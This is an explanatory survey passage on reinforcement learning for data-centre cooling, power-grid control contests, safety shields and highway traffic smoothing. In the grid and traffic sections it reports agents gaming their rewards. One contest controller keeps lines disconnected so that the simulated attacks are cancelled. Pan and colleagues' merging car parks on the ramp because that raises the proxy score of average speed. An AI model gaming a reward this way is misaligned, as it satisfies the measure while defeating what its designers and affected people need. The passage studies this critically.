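A single reward with fixed prices has nonetheless worked in a production data centre. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for two server rooms that host a large Chinese video-sharing site. Each room had ten or eleven air-cooling units, and the agent set the fan speed and the water valve of each one. It learned from 15 to 20 months of records for each room, without a simulator. The reward was

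r = r₀ − β₁ Σ f³ − β₂ Σ ln(1 + e^(T − 25)) − β₃ Σ v − β₄ Σ ln(1 + e^(L − limit))

where f is a unit's fan speed, v its valve opening and L the temperature of the air leaving it, while T is the temperature at a sensor in the aisle that supplies cold air to the servers. The constant r₀ only keeps the total positive. Fan power rises with the cube of speed, so running a fan 10 percent slower cuts its power by 27 percent. The penalty for warm air rises gradually: it is about 0.05 at 22°C, 0.69 at the 25-degree limit and 3.05 at 28 degrees.

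Zhan and colleagues set the four weights in the agent's reward without asking the operators. They divided each term by its average in the records, which gave all four a similar influence. They then multiplied the penalty for warm air by 5 and by 10 on a small testbed with 22 servers. Energy use barely changed, and the cold aisle stayed within its limit every time. Getting exact weights from operators may therefore matter less where an agent can save energy without coming near a limit. This evidence is thin, since each run lasted six hours and the testbed had a single cooling unit.

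Training penalised the agent for departing from the recorded actions, so that it would not overrate actions missing from the records. The training also used a model of the room's heat flows whose predictions forward and backward in time had to agree, which discouraged physically implausible ones. On the testbed, two rival learning methods let the cold aisle get too warm. As a further precaution, the data centre's operator let the agent control only four units per room at first, then six, and eventually all of them.

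In more than 2,000 hours of operation, Zhan and colleagues saw no violation of the temperature limits, and energy use fell by 14 to 21 percent relative to the PID controllers. That percentage covers only the air-cooling units, whose energy use was measured relative to the servers' consumption. In the second room, full control saved about 7 kilowatts while the servers drew about 620. These savings exclude the chillers that supply the cold water, although the agent tended to open the water valves wider. Zhan and colleagues checked for effects on the cold-water supply and found the water temperature and pump speed steady, but they did not report the chillers' energy use. The comparison is also less controlled than BCOOLER's alternating days, because the PID figures come from a few hours on two days in May and the full-control figures from a few days between 30 October and 12 November.

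Meta instead trained its agent in a physics-based simulator. The company cools its data centres with outside air, and the agent sets how much air the fans supply. Starting from real past conditions, Meta tested different airflows in the simulator and trained the agent to reproduce those with the best results. The simulator could also generate weather missing from the records, and it made the method usable in new buildings with no records. The agent has directly controlled the airflow setpoint in one data centre region since a pilot began in 2021, and Meta reports that the region has used 20 percent less fan energy and 4 percent less water on average.

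In *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe a system that tests a stock of trained policies on a continuously updated simulated model of the plant. Experts verify the system's choice before it reaches the equipment. On a real data centre cooling system, this approach used up to 4.09 percent less energy than conventional control.

### What the savings are percentages of

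| System | Compared with | Reported saving | Energy counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and Gao | same site, recommendations off | 40% | cooling |
| Gamble and Gao | the plant's own past | 12%, rising to about 30% | energy per unit of cooling |
| Luo and colleagues | tuned rules on alternate days | 9% and 13% | chilled-water plant |
| Meta | original airflow setpoints | 20% | supply fans |
| Zhan and colleagues | PID control on other dates | 14–21% | air-cooling units, per unit of server energy |
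| Zhang and colleagues | conventional control | up to 4.09% | cooling system |

These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the savings are calculated as fractions of different totals and against different baselines. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always directly comparable and may be a poor guide to what operators can achieve at their own facilities. It notes that people still cite Google's figure from 2016.

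The baseline may matter most when judging a learning agent's savings. Jadhav and Liu built a detailed model of the cooling system of Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee, and found that its pumps were moving 2.9 times as much water as safety required. In their model, standard optimisation without learning saved 20.4 percent by adjusting the flow, and 30.1 percent by adjusting the supply temperature as well. Limits on how quickly the equipment can change its settings reduced the latter figure to 27.8 percent. A learning agent on the same plant could have shown large savings simply because the pumps were running too hard.

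Evidence from real buildings is scarce. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) classified 28 studies of methods for controlling data centres. Eighteen had tested their method only in simulation, and three reported results from a production facility. The exact proportions are uncertain because one person classified the studies from their abstracts. None measured water use, so Meta's 4 percent figure is unusual. Operators have meanwhile become more doubtful about AI. Zhang and colleagues cite industry surveys in which the share of respondents who trusted AI to make operating decisions fell from 76 percent in 2022 to 58 percent in 2024.

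Percentage savings also don't reflect the work of moving an agent to another building. Luo and colleagues used the same underlying algorithm at both sites, but found that no off-the-shelf method worked without substantial changes, many of which depended on knowledge of cooling equipment. At the first site, they found sensors whose readings were stuck on one value, jumped suddenly or used different units from the constraints. With a checklist of these faults, they inspected the data at the second site much faster.

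## Operating an electricity transmission grid

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage from power stations to the local networks that supply homes and factories. Its operators watch it around the clock from control centres, and a serious mistake can black out a region. BCOOLER could learn on working cooling plants because the plants could switch back to the old rules and the managers tolerated small violations. Grid operators can't give an agent that freedom, so researchers train and test agents in simulation.

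### What operators decide

Operators have to keep the current in every line below the line's limit, hold the voltage within a set range and match generation to consumption at every moment. They can't send power down a chosen line, because electricity divides itself among the available paths according to their resistance. They can only change the paths, or change where power enters and leaves the grid. Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation*, list the remedies for an overload from cheapest to most expensive:

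- switching a line in or out of service
- splitting or joining the *busbars* of a substation, which are the conductors that its lines, generators and customers connect to
- *redispatch*, which means telling some generators to produce more and others less
- disconnecting customers

The first two change the grid's *topology*, the pattern of its connections. These changes cost almost nothing, but there are a great many to choose from. A test grid with only 14 substations can be arranged in more than 23 million ways, according to *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach* (Subramanian, Viebahn and colleagues, 2020). Operators can't simulate them all, so they rely on experience.

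Suppose three identical lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts, carry 240 megawatts to a city. Each carries 80, so none is overloaded. If lightning takes out one line, the other two carry 120 each. They heat up and sag until one touches a tree or its protection equipment disconnects it. The last line then carries 240 and fails too. Kelly and colleagues attribute the 2003 North American blackout to a sagging line.

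To prevent such cascades, operators normally follow the *N-1* rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single component. Under this rule, the three lines together may carry only 200 megawatts, because any two must be able to carry the whole load. At 240 megawatts, the operators would be breaking the rule, although every reading on their screens would look normal.

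The rule also makes blackouts rare, so there is little data on how they develop. An agent trained on a well-run grid's records would have the same problem as the pump agent that learned from a careful operator, because the records hardly ever show what happens after bad decisions. Nobody could justify causing blackouts to collect that data, and Kelly and colleagues rule out training by trial and error on the physical network.

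### The Grid2Op simulator

In 2019, the French transmission operator RTE launched a series of contests called Learning to Run a Power Network. All but the first used Grid2Op, an open-source simulator that RTE built for them. Every five simulated minutes, the agent receives the state of the grid, including generation, consumption, the flow on each line and how everything is connected. It can then switch a line on or off, rearrange the connections within a substation, change generation, use storage or do nothing.

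A line's *loading* is its flow divided by its limit. If it stays above 1 for about three steps, the simulator disconnects the line. After changing a line or substation, an agent must wait, typically three steps, before changing it again. The run ends in failure if any generator or group of customers loses its connection.

The score in the first contest added up the spare capacity of all the lines. A line with margin m, meaning 1 minus its loading, contributed

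1 − (1 − m)²

and an overloaded line contributed 0. A line at half its limit therefore added 0.75, and a line at 90 percent added 0.19. But a line at 105 percent and a line at 150 percent both added 0, so an agent gained nothing by reducing a severe overload to a mild one. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers*, acknowledge that this made their score a poor training reward. One of the leading teams wrote its own reward, with a strong penalty for overloads.

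Including too many objectives in a reward can also hurt an agent's performance. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, trained the same agent with different rewards on the 14-substation grid, where a full run lasts 28 days, or 8,064 steps. The agent lasted 7,937 steps on average when the reward measured only whether the grid survived, but 4,484 when it combined several objectives.

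Later contests scored agents on a scale where −100 meant immediate failure, 0 meant performing as well as an agent that did nothing, and 80 meant completing every scenario. Agents could earn the last 20 points by reducing costs.

### Who won the contests

*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), shows that most of the contests added new difficulties.

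| Contest | What was new | Winning method |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 substations, topology changes only | two learned agents, a deep Q-network and an actor-critic |
| Spring 2020 | 36 substations, planned maintenance | actor-critic that values the resulting topology |
| Summer 2020 | attacks on lines; a second grid with 118 substations | neural network that proposes actions, with simulation to choose among them |
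| 2021 | agent must raise an alarm when it needs help | hand-written rules around a learned network |
| 2022 | 40 percent renewable energy | tree search in the style of AlphaZero, plus optimised redispatch |
| 2023 | repeat of 2022 | learned agent plus optimised redispatch |

AlphaZero is DeepMind's game-playing program, which searches through possible moves with the help of a neural network.

Contest agents rarely relied on their learned part alone. Since 2019, they have taken no action until some line's loading passes a threshold. Many also follow fixed rules for reconnecting lines and for returning to the standard topology in quiet periods. Only one solution in the survey, one of the 2019 winners, never tested its actions in the simulator before taking them. It completed all ten test scenarios, each one to three days long, but when Marot and colleagues later ran it on a batch of month-long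 scenarios, it failed on 11.

Methods without any learning have done nearly as well. They took second and third place in 2022, and the runners-up had tried learned agents and found them no better. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches by improving both the learned version of an agent that came second in 2020 and the rule-based version from which it had been trained. The improved rules scored up to 27 percent higher than the original ones and about as well as the learned agent. The learned agent was faster because the rules had to simulate many actions before picking one.

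By 2026, planning had become fast enough to weaken that argument. In *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026) describe a controller with no learned decision rule that they entered in that year's contest. It generates candidate actions by optimisation, simulates each one ten minutes ahead and picks the best. It placed among the top five and completed 189 of 208 week-long test scenarios on a grid with 118 substations, making 99 percent of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds. The team also tried adding learned components. A network that proposed extra actions made no detectable difference, a learned value function only tied with the hand-written ranking, and a learned policy did worse after training than before. The team notes that these results may reflect the particular models more than learning in general.

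Zetto and colleagues report better results for learning on the small grid. Their AlphaZero-style agent survived 98.43 percent of the period, against 91.80 percent for an agent trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient method, and 10.5 percent for doing nothing. Much of this performance came from search, since a version that searched without a learned policy or value function to guide it still survived 7,220 steps, or 90 percent of the period. Zetto and colleagues conclude that pure reinforcement learning isn't sufficient.

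### Leaving lines open to stop attacks

The 2026 contest simulated sudden outages as attacks on power lines. Each of the grid's three regions had a short list of lines that could be attacked. If any line on a region's list was already out of service, the simulator cancelled the attack there. Krame Kadurha and colleagues noticed this rule and had their controller keep one listed line disconnected in each region. Across 764 local test scenarios, attacks fell from 2,378 to 62, and the controller completed 706 scenarios instead of 679.

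On a real grid, disconnecting a line would not prevent lightning strikes, and it would leave less capacity to absorb the next failure. The contest's designers wanted controllers that withstand outages, but this policy raises the score by preventing the attacks meant to test them. Krame Kadurha and colleagues did this deliberately and explain it openly, including the danger from an attacker who could choose another target. Because fewer attacks mean longer survival and more reward, a learning agent could find the same policy by trial and error, without providing an explanation.

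The rule also distorted a comparison of simple methods. A controller that only reconnected lines as soon as possible, which is sensible practice, completed 92 scenarios, while one that did nothing completed 152. Each reconnection exposed the region to attack again.

### Putting a price on violations

A *constrained Markov decision process* separates safety from reward. Each step produces a cost as well as a reward, and the agent must maximise its expected return while keeping its expected total cost within a budget d. If the cost is 1 for every violation and 0 otherwise, d is the highest average number of violations that people will accept.

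The usual way to train such an agent is to put a price on violations. Write J for the expected return of a policy and C for its expected cost. Training raises

J − λ (C − d)

where λ, the *multiplier*, is the price. If the agent exceeds its budget, the training algorithm raises λ, and if the agent stays below the budget, the algorithm lowers it. Engineers no longer have to guess the right penalty, as they did with the pump, but they do have to name a budget.

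Suppose that at each decision the agent can take a risky action, which gives a reward of 10 with a 0.1 chance of a violation, or a safe one, which gives a reward of 8 with no chance of one. With a penalty of λ per violation, the risky action is worth 10 − 0.1λ on average. The two actions are worth the same when λ is 20, and the safe one is better when λ is higher.

With a budget of 0.05 expected violations per decision, always choosing the safe action stays within the budget and earns 8. Choosing each action half the time also stays within it and earns 9, the most any policy can earn under this budget. The penalty per violation therefore hovers around 20, and the agent switches between the two actions as the penalty moves above and below that value. The agent satisfies the constraint but still has a violation in one decision out of twenty on average. Over 100 decisions, the chance of at least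 one violation is more than 99 percent.

A limit on the average makes sense for warm hours in a building but is much harder to defend for blackouts, where one violation can outweigh years of savings. Lowering the budget to 0.001 would make violations rarer, but the agent would still use the whole budget whenever that increased its reward.

The agent also causes violations during training. Suppose λ starts at 0 and the algorithm adjusts it after every 100 decisions, adding ten times the amount by which the violation rate exceeds the budget. The agent begins by always taking the risky action, so each adjustment adds about 0.5, and λ reaches 20 after 40 adjustments. By then the agent has caused about 400 violations. In a simulator, these waste only computing time. Multiplier methods often work well in practice, but as Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Shielding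 for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, they can't guarantee safety at any given moment.

### How a shield works

A *shield* is a separate component that checks each action the agent proposes and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones. Building one requires a model of the environment and a list of bad states, such as any state in which customers have lost supply. A computer marks the bad states, then marks any state where every available action could lead to a marked state. It repeats the second step until it finds no more states to mark. Every unmarked state then has at least one action that can lead only to unmarked states, and the shield allows only such actions.

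Suppose the three lines to the city carry 60 megawatts each, and the agent proposes to disconnect one. The other two would then carry 90 each, which is within their limits, so a check of only the next step would approve the action. But if one of those two then failed, the last line would have to carry 180 and the city would lose its supply. A shield blocks the action only if its model includes the possibility of a line failure, because the computer will then have marked the two-line state as unsafe.

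*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) sets out two guarantees of a classical shield. First, if the system starts in a safe state, it never reaches a bad one, however badly the agent has learned. Second, if the agent's own policy would never have reached a bad state, the shield never interferes. Both guarantees hold in the model, but they hold on the real system only as far as the model describes every relevant possibility correctly.

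If a shield's model of the grid allows any number of lines to fail at once, however improbably, then every state could lead to a blackout and the computer would mark them all as unsafe. Infrastructure never has zero risk, so a useful shield has to limit the probability of a bad outcome rather than rule it out.

One common type of shield compares each action with the safest one available and blocks the action if it adds too much risk. Heck and colleagues show that this does not guarantee a limit on the total risk. If the shield allows an extra risk of 1 percent at every decision, the total over 20 decisions can reach 18 percent.

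They also prove that no shield can both keep the total risk within a limit and leave alone every policy that already meets it. Suppose a day is equally likely to be calm or windy, a reckless action always causes a failure, and the limit is a 50 percent chance of failure. A policy that is reckless on only one kind of day is within the limit, but a policy that is reckless on both is certain to fail. On a windy day, the shield cannot observe what the agent would have done on a calm one. To keep the always-reckless policy within the limit, it must block the reckless action on at least one kind of day, and so it also interferes with the policy that is reckless only on that kind of day, which was acceptable.

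Heck and colleagues therefore propose shields that compromise on either safety or the range of actions they allow. Their optimistic shield keeps a running total of the risk the agent has taken and allows only the safest actions once the total reaches the limit. It blocked few actions in their tests, but its safety guarantee is weak. Their pessimistic shield treats everything it can't observe as the worst case. It is safe, but it was no more permissive than a classical shield. A third kind starts out strict and allows more actions as it processes records of past decisions. It keeps its safety guarantee throughout, but may need very large records to become permissive.

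### Shields built from uncertain data

These designs assume the probabilities are known. For cases where engineers must estimate them from data, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replace each estimate with a range and build the shield for the worst case within it. Suppose an action has caused no failure in 100 trials. The simple estimate of its risk is 0, but a 95 percent confidence interval of the kind they use extends to 3.6 percent. If the limit were 1 percent, a shield based on the simple estimate would already allow the action, while one built for the worst case would block it until about 370 trials had passed without a failure.

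Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested both kinds on three small problems, including a version of the video game Pac-Man, with an overall confidence level of 95 percent. Their robust shields met the required safety level, while shields based on simple estimates often fell short unless they had a lot of data. The robust shields earned less reward when data was scarce, and sometimes there was too little data to build one.

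For rare failures, even this method needs an assumption from outside the data, because no number of trials can prove that something never happens. Engineers must either know which events are possible or assume a minimum probability for each. The trials in these experiments also came from a simulator, and if it omits a way that lines can fail, the ranges will be wrong even though they are narrow.

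### A shielded agent on simulated grids

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a two-layer control system in Grid2Op. A policy trained with PPO proposed a general change to the topology, and a shield simulated the next step and vetoed the proposal if any line would be overloaded. Malik compared this hierarchical system with an ordinary "flat" policy, with and without the shield. The agents trained only on the 14-substation grid, and Malik tested them there with a forced line outage and on a larger grid. Every run lasted at most 200 steps, or just under 17 simulated hours.

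| Test | Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Average vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training grid, forced outage | flat | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| | flat with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| | hierarchical with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Unseen larger grid | flat | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| | shield only | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| | hierarchical, no shield | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| | hierarchical with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

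In the outage results, averaged over 20 runs, the shield helped a lot and the hierarchy helped further. Malik describes safety as enforced at run time regardless of the quality of the policy, yet the flat policy with a shield had an average peak loading of 1.14, well over the limit. A shield that looks one step ahead can't keep the grid out of states where a single outage causes an overload, and vetoing actions doesn't remove the overload once it exists. In the main text, the shield replaces a vetoed action with the nearest safe one, but in the appendix it replaces it with doing nothing, which would leave an overload as it was.

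On the unseen grid, all four controllers survived every step, and the plain flat policy had almost the same peak loading as the full system. Malik presents this test as evidence that the layered design generalises, but it was probably too easy or too short to tell the controllers apart. The hierarchical policy without its shield had the highest loading of the four, and Malik did not report how it performed without the shield in the outage test, so it is uncertain how much the hierarchy contributes.

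Malik says the one-step simulation is an obstacle to real use, because a working shield would need a fast and reliable substitute for the simulator. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *From Vision to Reality* describes a neural network, GENCO, that calculates power flows orders of magnitude faster than classical tools. It handled the loss of up to 20 components better than the simplified "DC" equations that engineers often use for speed. Making accurate predictions for entirely new grids without further training remains an open challenge.

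### What the simulator leaves out

Grid2Op calculates power flows realistically, but it automatically controls voltage and balances generation with consumption, which are two of the operators' three main duties. Subramanian and colleagues add that their study left out the N-1 rule and the fast electrical disturbances that follow a switching action. An action that looks safe in such a simulation could still be unacceptable on a real grid.

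The contests also use smaller grids than real operators do. The largest has 118 substations, whereas the German data in *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut* (2026) covers roughly 3,000 nodes and 5,000 branches. In the contests, one agent controls the whole grid, although control of real grids is often decentralised. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which several agents share the work.

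Subramanian and colleagues report that their agent successfully operated the simulated 14-substation grid in 965 of 1,000 week-long scenarios. However, the agent chose its actions partly at random and had at least 14 attempts at each scenario, and a scenario counted as a success if any attempt succeeded. That is a reasonable test for a tool that suggests actions to an operator, who can discard the bad ones, but an agent in direct control would get only one attempt.

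### What operators use today

*Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) reports that experts currently propose topology changes from experience and check them with power-flow calculations. Belgian operators aim to find a solution in under 30 minutes. Any automatic tool must leave part of that time for people to review its proposals, especially since the method in this study checks only steady flows, and operators must still study short circuits and stability.

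Two recent studies apply optimisation, rather than reinforcement learning, to real data from grid operators. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026) presents a decision-support tool for day-ahead planning and tests it on data from the Dutch operator TenneT. Its exhaustive search found useful plans that an evolutionary algorithm had missed. The other, a German study, ran its optimiser on 71 past days, but the results could not be fairly compared with what operators had done, partly because the model left out some operating constraints.

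None of these works reports a learned policy directly controlling a real transmission grid. Protection equipment already disconnects failing lines within milliseconds without human approval. But engineers set that equipment to respond to specific conditions, which makes its behaviour much easier to predict than a neural network's.

Subramanian and colleagues, who include staff of TenneT and RTE, argue against going further. They consider it undesirable to make an algorithm responsible for critical infrastructure, and they do not expect algorithms to be dependable enough in the foreseeable future. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) adds that operators must be able to audit a learned controller's recommendations, however well the controller scores on benchmarks.

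The main reply is that carrying on as before also has risks. The survey by van der Sar and colleagues cites a forecast that Dutch electricity consumption will grow by 30 percent between 2024 and 2033, while the share of controllable sources falls by about 40 percent. Flows will become harder to predict, and operators' experience of the old grid will be less useful. An agent might find cheap topology changes that no operator would think of. This is a good argument for better ways to search for such changes, but better search doesn't require giving an agent direct control of the grid, and the contest results suggest that the search method need not be learned.

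Direct control by an agent would matter most when operators have no time to review its proposals. A contest agent has about 15 minutes to relieve an overload, which is less than Belgian operators allow themselves to find a topology solution. But the N-1 rule exists largely so that operators don't have to act that quickly. If they have prepared the grid to survive the loss of any one line, the first failure leaves every remaining line within its limits, and they have time to consider a proposal before the next failure.

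## Steering cars to smooth highway traffic

In November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium, a group of universities working with car makers and the Tennessee Department of Transportation, tested learned controllers by sending 100 partly automated cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville. Drivers could correct a car's mistake at once. The consortium hoped to smooth the flow of all the traffic, most of which it did not control. Its engineers had noticed in advance that a car could earn reward by stopping, and guarded against it. In a simulated study published the same year, agents with a different reward learned to earn it by stopping.

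### How a jam forms without an obstacle

When a car slows slightly, the driver behind reacts late and brakes a little harder, and so does the next driver. If each driver enlarges the dip in speed by 10 percent, a dip of 1 metre per second grows to almost 11 after 25 cars. This creates a stop-and-go wave that travels backwards through the traffic and wastes fuel as cars repeatedly brake and accelerate.

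*Designing, simulating, and performing the 100-AV field test for the CIRCLES consortium* (Ameli, McQuade and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 22 cars drove around a 230-metre ring with no obstacle, and small differences in speed grew into a stop-and-go wave. A car that leaves a larger gap can absorb the wave by slowing gently while the gap shrinks, so the cars behind don't have to brake hard. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern, Cui and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea on a ring road. A stable wave formed after about 90 seconds, and one automated car among some 20 human drivers removed it, according to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023). Ameli and colleagues report that ordinary adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed or a set gap to the car ahead, makes waves worse.

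A ring has one lane and no exits. On a highway, other drivers can move into the gap ahead of a controlled car, and many never follow one.

### Training on recorded drives

*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a controller with two layers. In the first, a central computer estimated conditions along the highway and sent each car a target speed. It used data from the cars and average speeds for half-mile stretches, which were about three minutes old. The second layer ran in each car and decided how closely to follow the target. On 97 of the 100 cars, this layer was a neural network trained with PPO, the policy-gradient method also used to train some of the grid agents.

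The network received the car's speed, the target speed, the current cruise control settings and a signal for whether a vehicle was within about 80 metres ahead, but not the distance to that vehicle. It output a new speed setting and one of three gap settings, equivalent to about 1.2, 1.5 or 2 seconds of driving. An onboard computer entered these electronically, as if someone were pressing the buttons on the steering wheel.

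The team trained the network in a simulator built from 8.8 hours of recorded driving on the same highway. A simulated lead car replayed a recording, the learning car followed it, and a line of simulated human drivers followed the learning car. The team chose settings for the simulated drivers that made waves grow. The reward at each step was

r = 1 − c₁ a² − c₂ (v − v*)² − c₃ E − c₄ X

where a is the car's acceleration, v its speed, v* the target speed and E the average fuel use. X is 1 if the gap to the car ahead is too small or too large, and 0 otherwise. The weights c₁ to c₄ set the importance of each term.

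In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) explain why a related controller needed the gap penalty. A car can save fuel and avoid acceleration by stopping or by keeping an unreasonably large gap. With their weights, the penalty for leaving the permitted range was 0.6 per step, more than three times the acceleration penalty for the hardest braking. A further penalty grew with the gap even inside the range, and a fixed rule made the car accelerate if it fell more than 120 metres and more than six seconds behind.

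The reward also counted the fuel used by 24 cars behind the controlled one. The policy could not observe those cars, but it didn't need to, because only training used the reward.

Lichtlé and colleagues report fuel savings of over 15 percent in simulation with 4 percent of cars automated. That figure comes from the best of six test drives in which the simulated drivers could change lanes. It is a 15.4 percent increase in miles per gallon, which corresponds to 13.3 percent less fuel. Miles per gallon rose by 6 to 9 percent on the other five drives. On the best drive, 5 percent fewer cars got through. Allowing larger gaps saved more fuel but usually let fewer cars through, so the designers had to decide how much delay to accept.

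### Limits on the policy

The policy controlled the cruise settings directly, but Lee and colleagues limited its choices. Software kept the speed setting between 15 miles per hour below and 5 above the car's average speed over the previous second, and within a range of 20 to 73 miles per hour. The policy therefore could not command a stop. The manufacturer's cruise control still controlled how the car reached the setting and kept its own safety features. The team also built a controller that commanded acceleration directly, but it bypassed the car's safety systems and needed separate software to prevent collisions.

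A trained driver sat in every car, steered it and could take over. This was a good safeguard against collisions, because the driver could see brake lights ahead, but not against making traffic worse, because a driver can hardly judge the fuel use of the twentieth car behind. To check the effect on traffic, the team relied on 276 cameras on 40 poles along 4.2 miles of highway and analysed their data afterwards.

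The test cars could also cause congestion off the highway. The team first planned a single loop of about 34 minutes. Ameli and colleagues calculated that 100 cars on this loop would add 176 vehicles an hour to a left turn that 355 vehicles already used, probably creating a long queue, so the team split the fleet between two overlapping routes. An evaluation of highway traffic alone could have missed this problem.

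### What the test measured

The team planned to measure fuel use, variation in speed and how often drivers braked. They had to estimate fuel use with models because the cameras recorded only movement. According to AutoVision News' *AI-Equipped Vehicles Could Help Smooth Traffic Congestion According to Recent Study*, the system recorded 143,010 miles and 3,780 hours of driving on 16 November alone, an average of about 38 miles per hour.

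Ameli and colleagues say only that preliminary analyses suggest a measurable effect on traffic. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, discuss smoother flow from the learned controller in simulation and on the road. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, report that a single car in one of the four lanes reduced variations in speed over time and between vehicles. Because that car followed an explicit formula, the result is evidence that automated cars can smooth traffic, but not that they can learn to do so through reinforcement learning.

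Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency* says that one car could influence up to 20 others, the same number as the human drivers in the ring-road experiment. An effect of this size is harder to establish on a highway, because nobody can observe the same rush hour with and without the automated cars. BCOOLER's engineers could alternate controllers daily for three months, but the highway test lasted only five days. Weather or one accident can change a whole morning's traffic.

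### The car that never merged

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) includes an experiment in which simulated cars had to join a busy highway from a ramp. A learned policy controlled the merging car's acceleration, and a standard model of human driving controlled the other cars. The *true reward*, which measured what the designers cared about, favoured short journeys and gentle acceleration. The policy was instead trained on a *proxy reward*, a measurable substitute, which was the average speed of all the cars.

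Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway cars slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp and left it there. An example with 20 highway cars and one merging car illustrates why the proxy reward favoured this:

| | Car merges | Car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the 20 highway cars | 27 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Speed of the merging car | 27 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Average speed | 27 m/s | 28.6 m/s |
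| Average time to travel 1 km | 37 s | at least 60 s |

The last figure assumes the stopped car has waited for ten minutes. After an hour, the average would be over 200 seconds, while the average speed would still be 28.6 metres per second. The stopped car lowers the proxy reward by the same small amount at each moment, however long its passengers have already waited.

At these speeds, stopping raises the average only if more than nine cars are on the highway. An engineer who tested the reward on a quiet road would see the car merge properly and might conclude that average speed was a good measure.

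Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents often scored higher on the proxy reward and lower on the true one. They varied network size, training length, action precision and observation quality. It is a little surprising that stopping a car takes a larger network than merging it. The experiment shows that the behavior changed as networks grew, but gives less insight into why the small ones did not learn such a simple strategy.

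### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

The full study covered nine proxy rewards in four simulated environments: traffic, a city's response to COVID, the Atari game *Riverraid* and insulin treatment for diabetes. Pan and colleagues sorted the errors in these rewards into three kinds.

- *Misweighting:* the proxy includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative importance. An example is a traffic reward with too small a penalty for acceleration.
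- *Ontological misspecification:* the proxy uses a different measure for the same concept, such as average speed in place of journey time.
- *Wrong scope:* the proxy measures too small an area or period. A city that monitors speeds only on highways may push congestion onto local streets.

The earlier cases fit this scheme fairly well. The pump's penalty of 3 for an empty tank was a wrong weight. Zhan and colleagues' reward risked an error of scope because it left out the chillers.

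| Environment | Error in the proxy reward | Kind | True reward fell? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | acceleration penalty too small | weights | no | no |
| Traffic | lane-change penalty too small | weights | yes | yes |
| Traffic | speed replaces journey time | concept | yes | yes |
| Traffic | speed measured only near the merge | scope | yes | yes |
| COVID | health cost too small | weights | no | no |
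| COVID | political cost ignored | concept | yes | yes |
| *Riverraid* | smooth movement counts too little | weights | no | no |
| *Riverraid* | penalty for shooting added | concept | no | no |
| Diabetes | health risk replaces cost | concept | yes | no |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, including one of the four with wrong weights and three of the four with wrong concepts. Nine cases are too few to estimate how common each failure is, especially since Pan and colleagues designed the errors themselves. The table may also undercount failures. The study lists the *Riverraid* proxy that undervalued smooth movement as harmless, but longer training on it eventually lowered the true reward.

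Whether the diabetes case counts as a failure depends on whose goal is taken as the true one. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, and found that the safer treatment cost more overall. They count this as a failure for a patient who needs the cheapest treatment, though a doctor could reasonably call it a success.

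In four cases, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly once the network passed a certain size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. In the COVID simulation, for example, larger networks imposed restrictions before there were visible signs of infection. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but it would have been politically damaging. Sudden shifts give people less warning than gradual failures, because a series of tests on smaller networks could look fine until the next size up fails.

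### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without measuring the true reward. They used a *trusted policy*, which people had checked and found acceptable, as a reference. A detector ran the unknown policy, compared its action probabilities with the trusted policy's in the same situations, and combined the differences over the run into a score.

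One measure of the difference is the Hellinger distance,

H = ½ Σ (√p − √q)²

where p and q are the probabilities that the two policies give to the same action. If one brakes with probability 0.9 and accelerates with probability 0.1, and the other does the reverse, the distance is 0.4. It is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies that never choose the same action.

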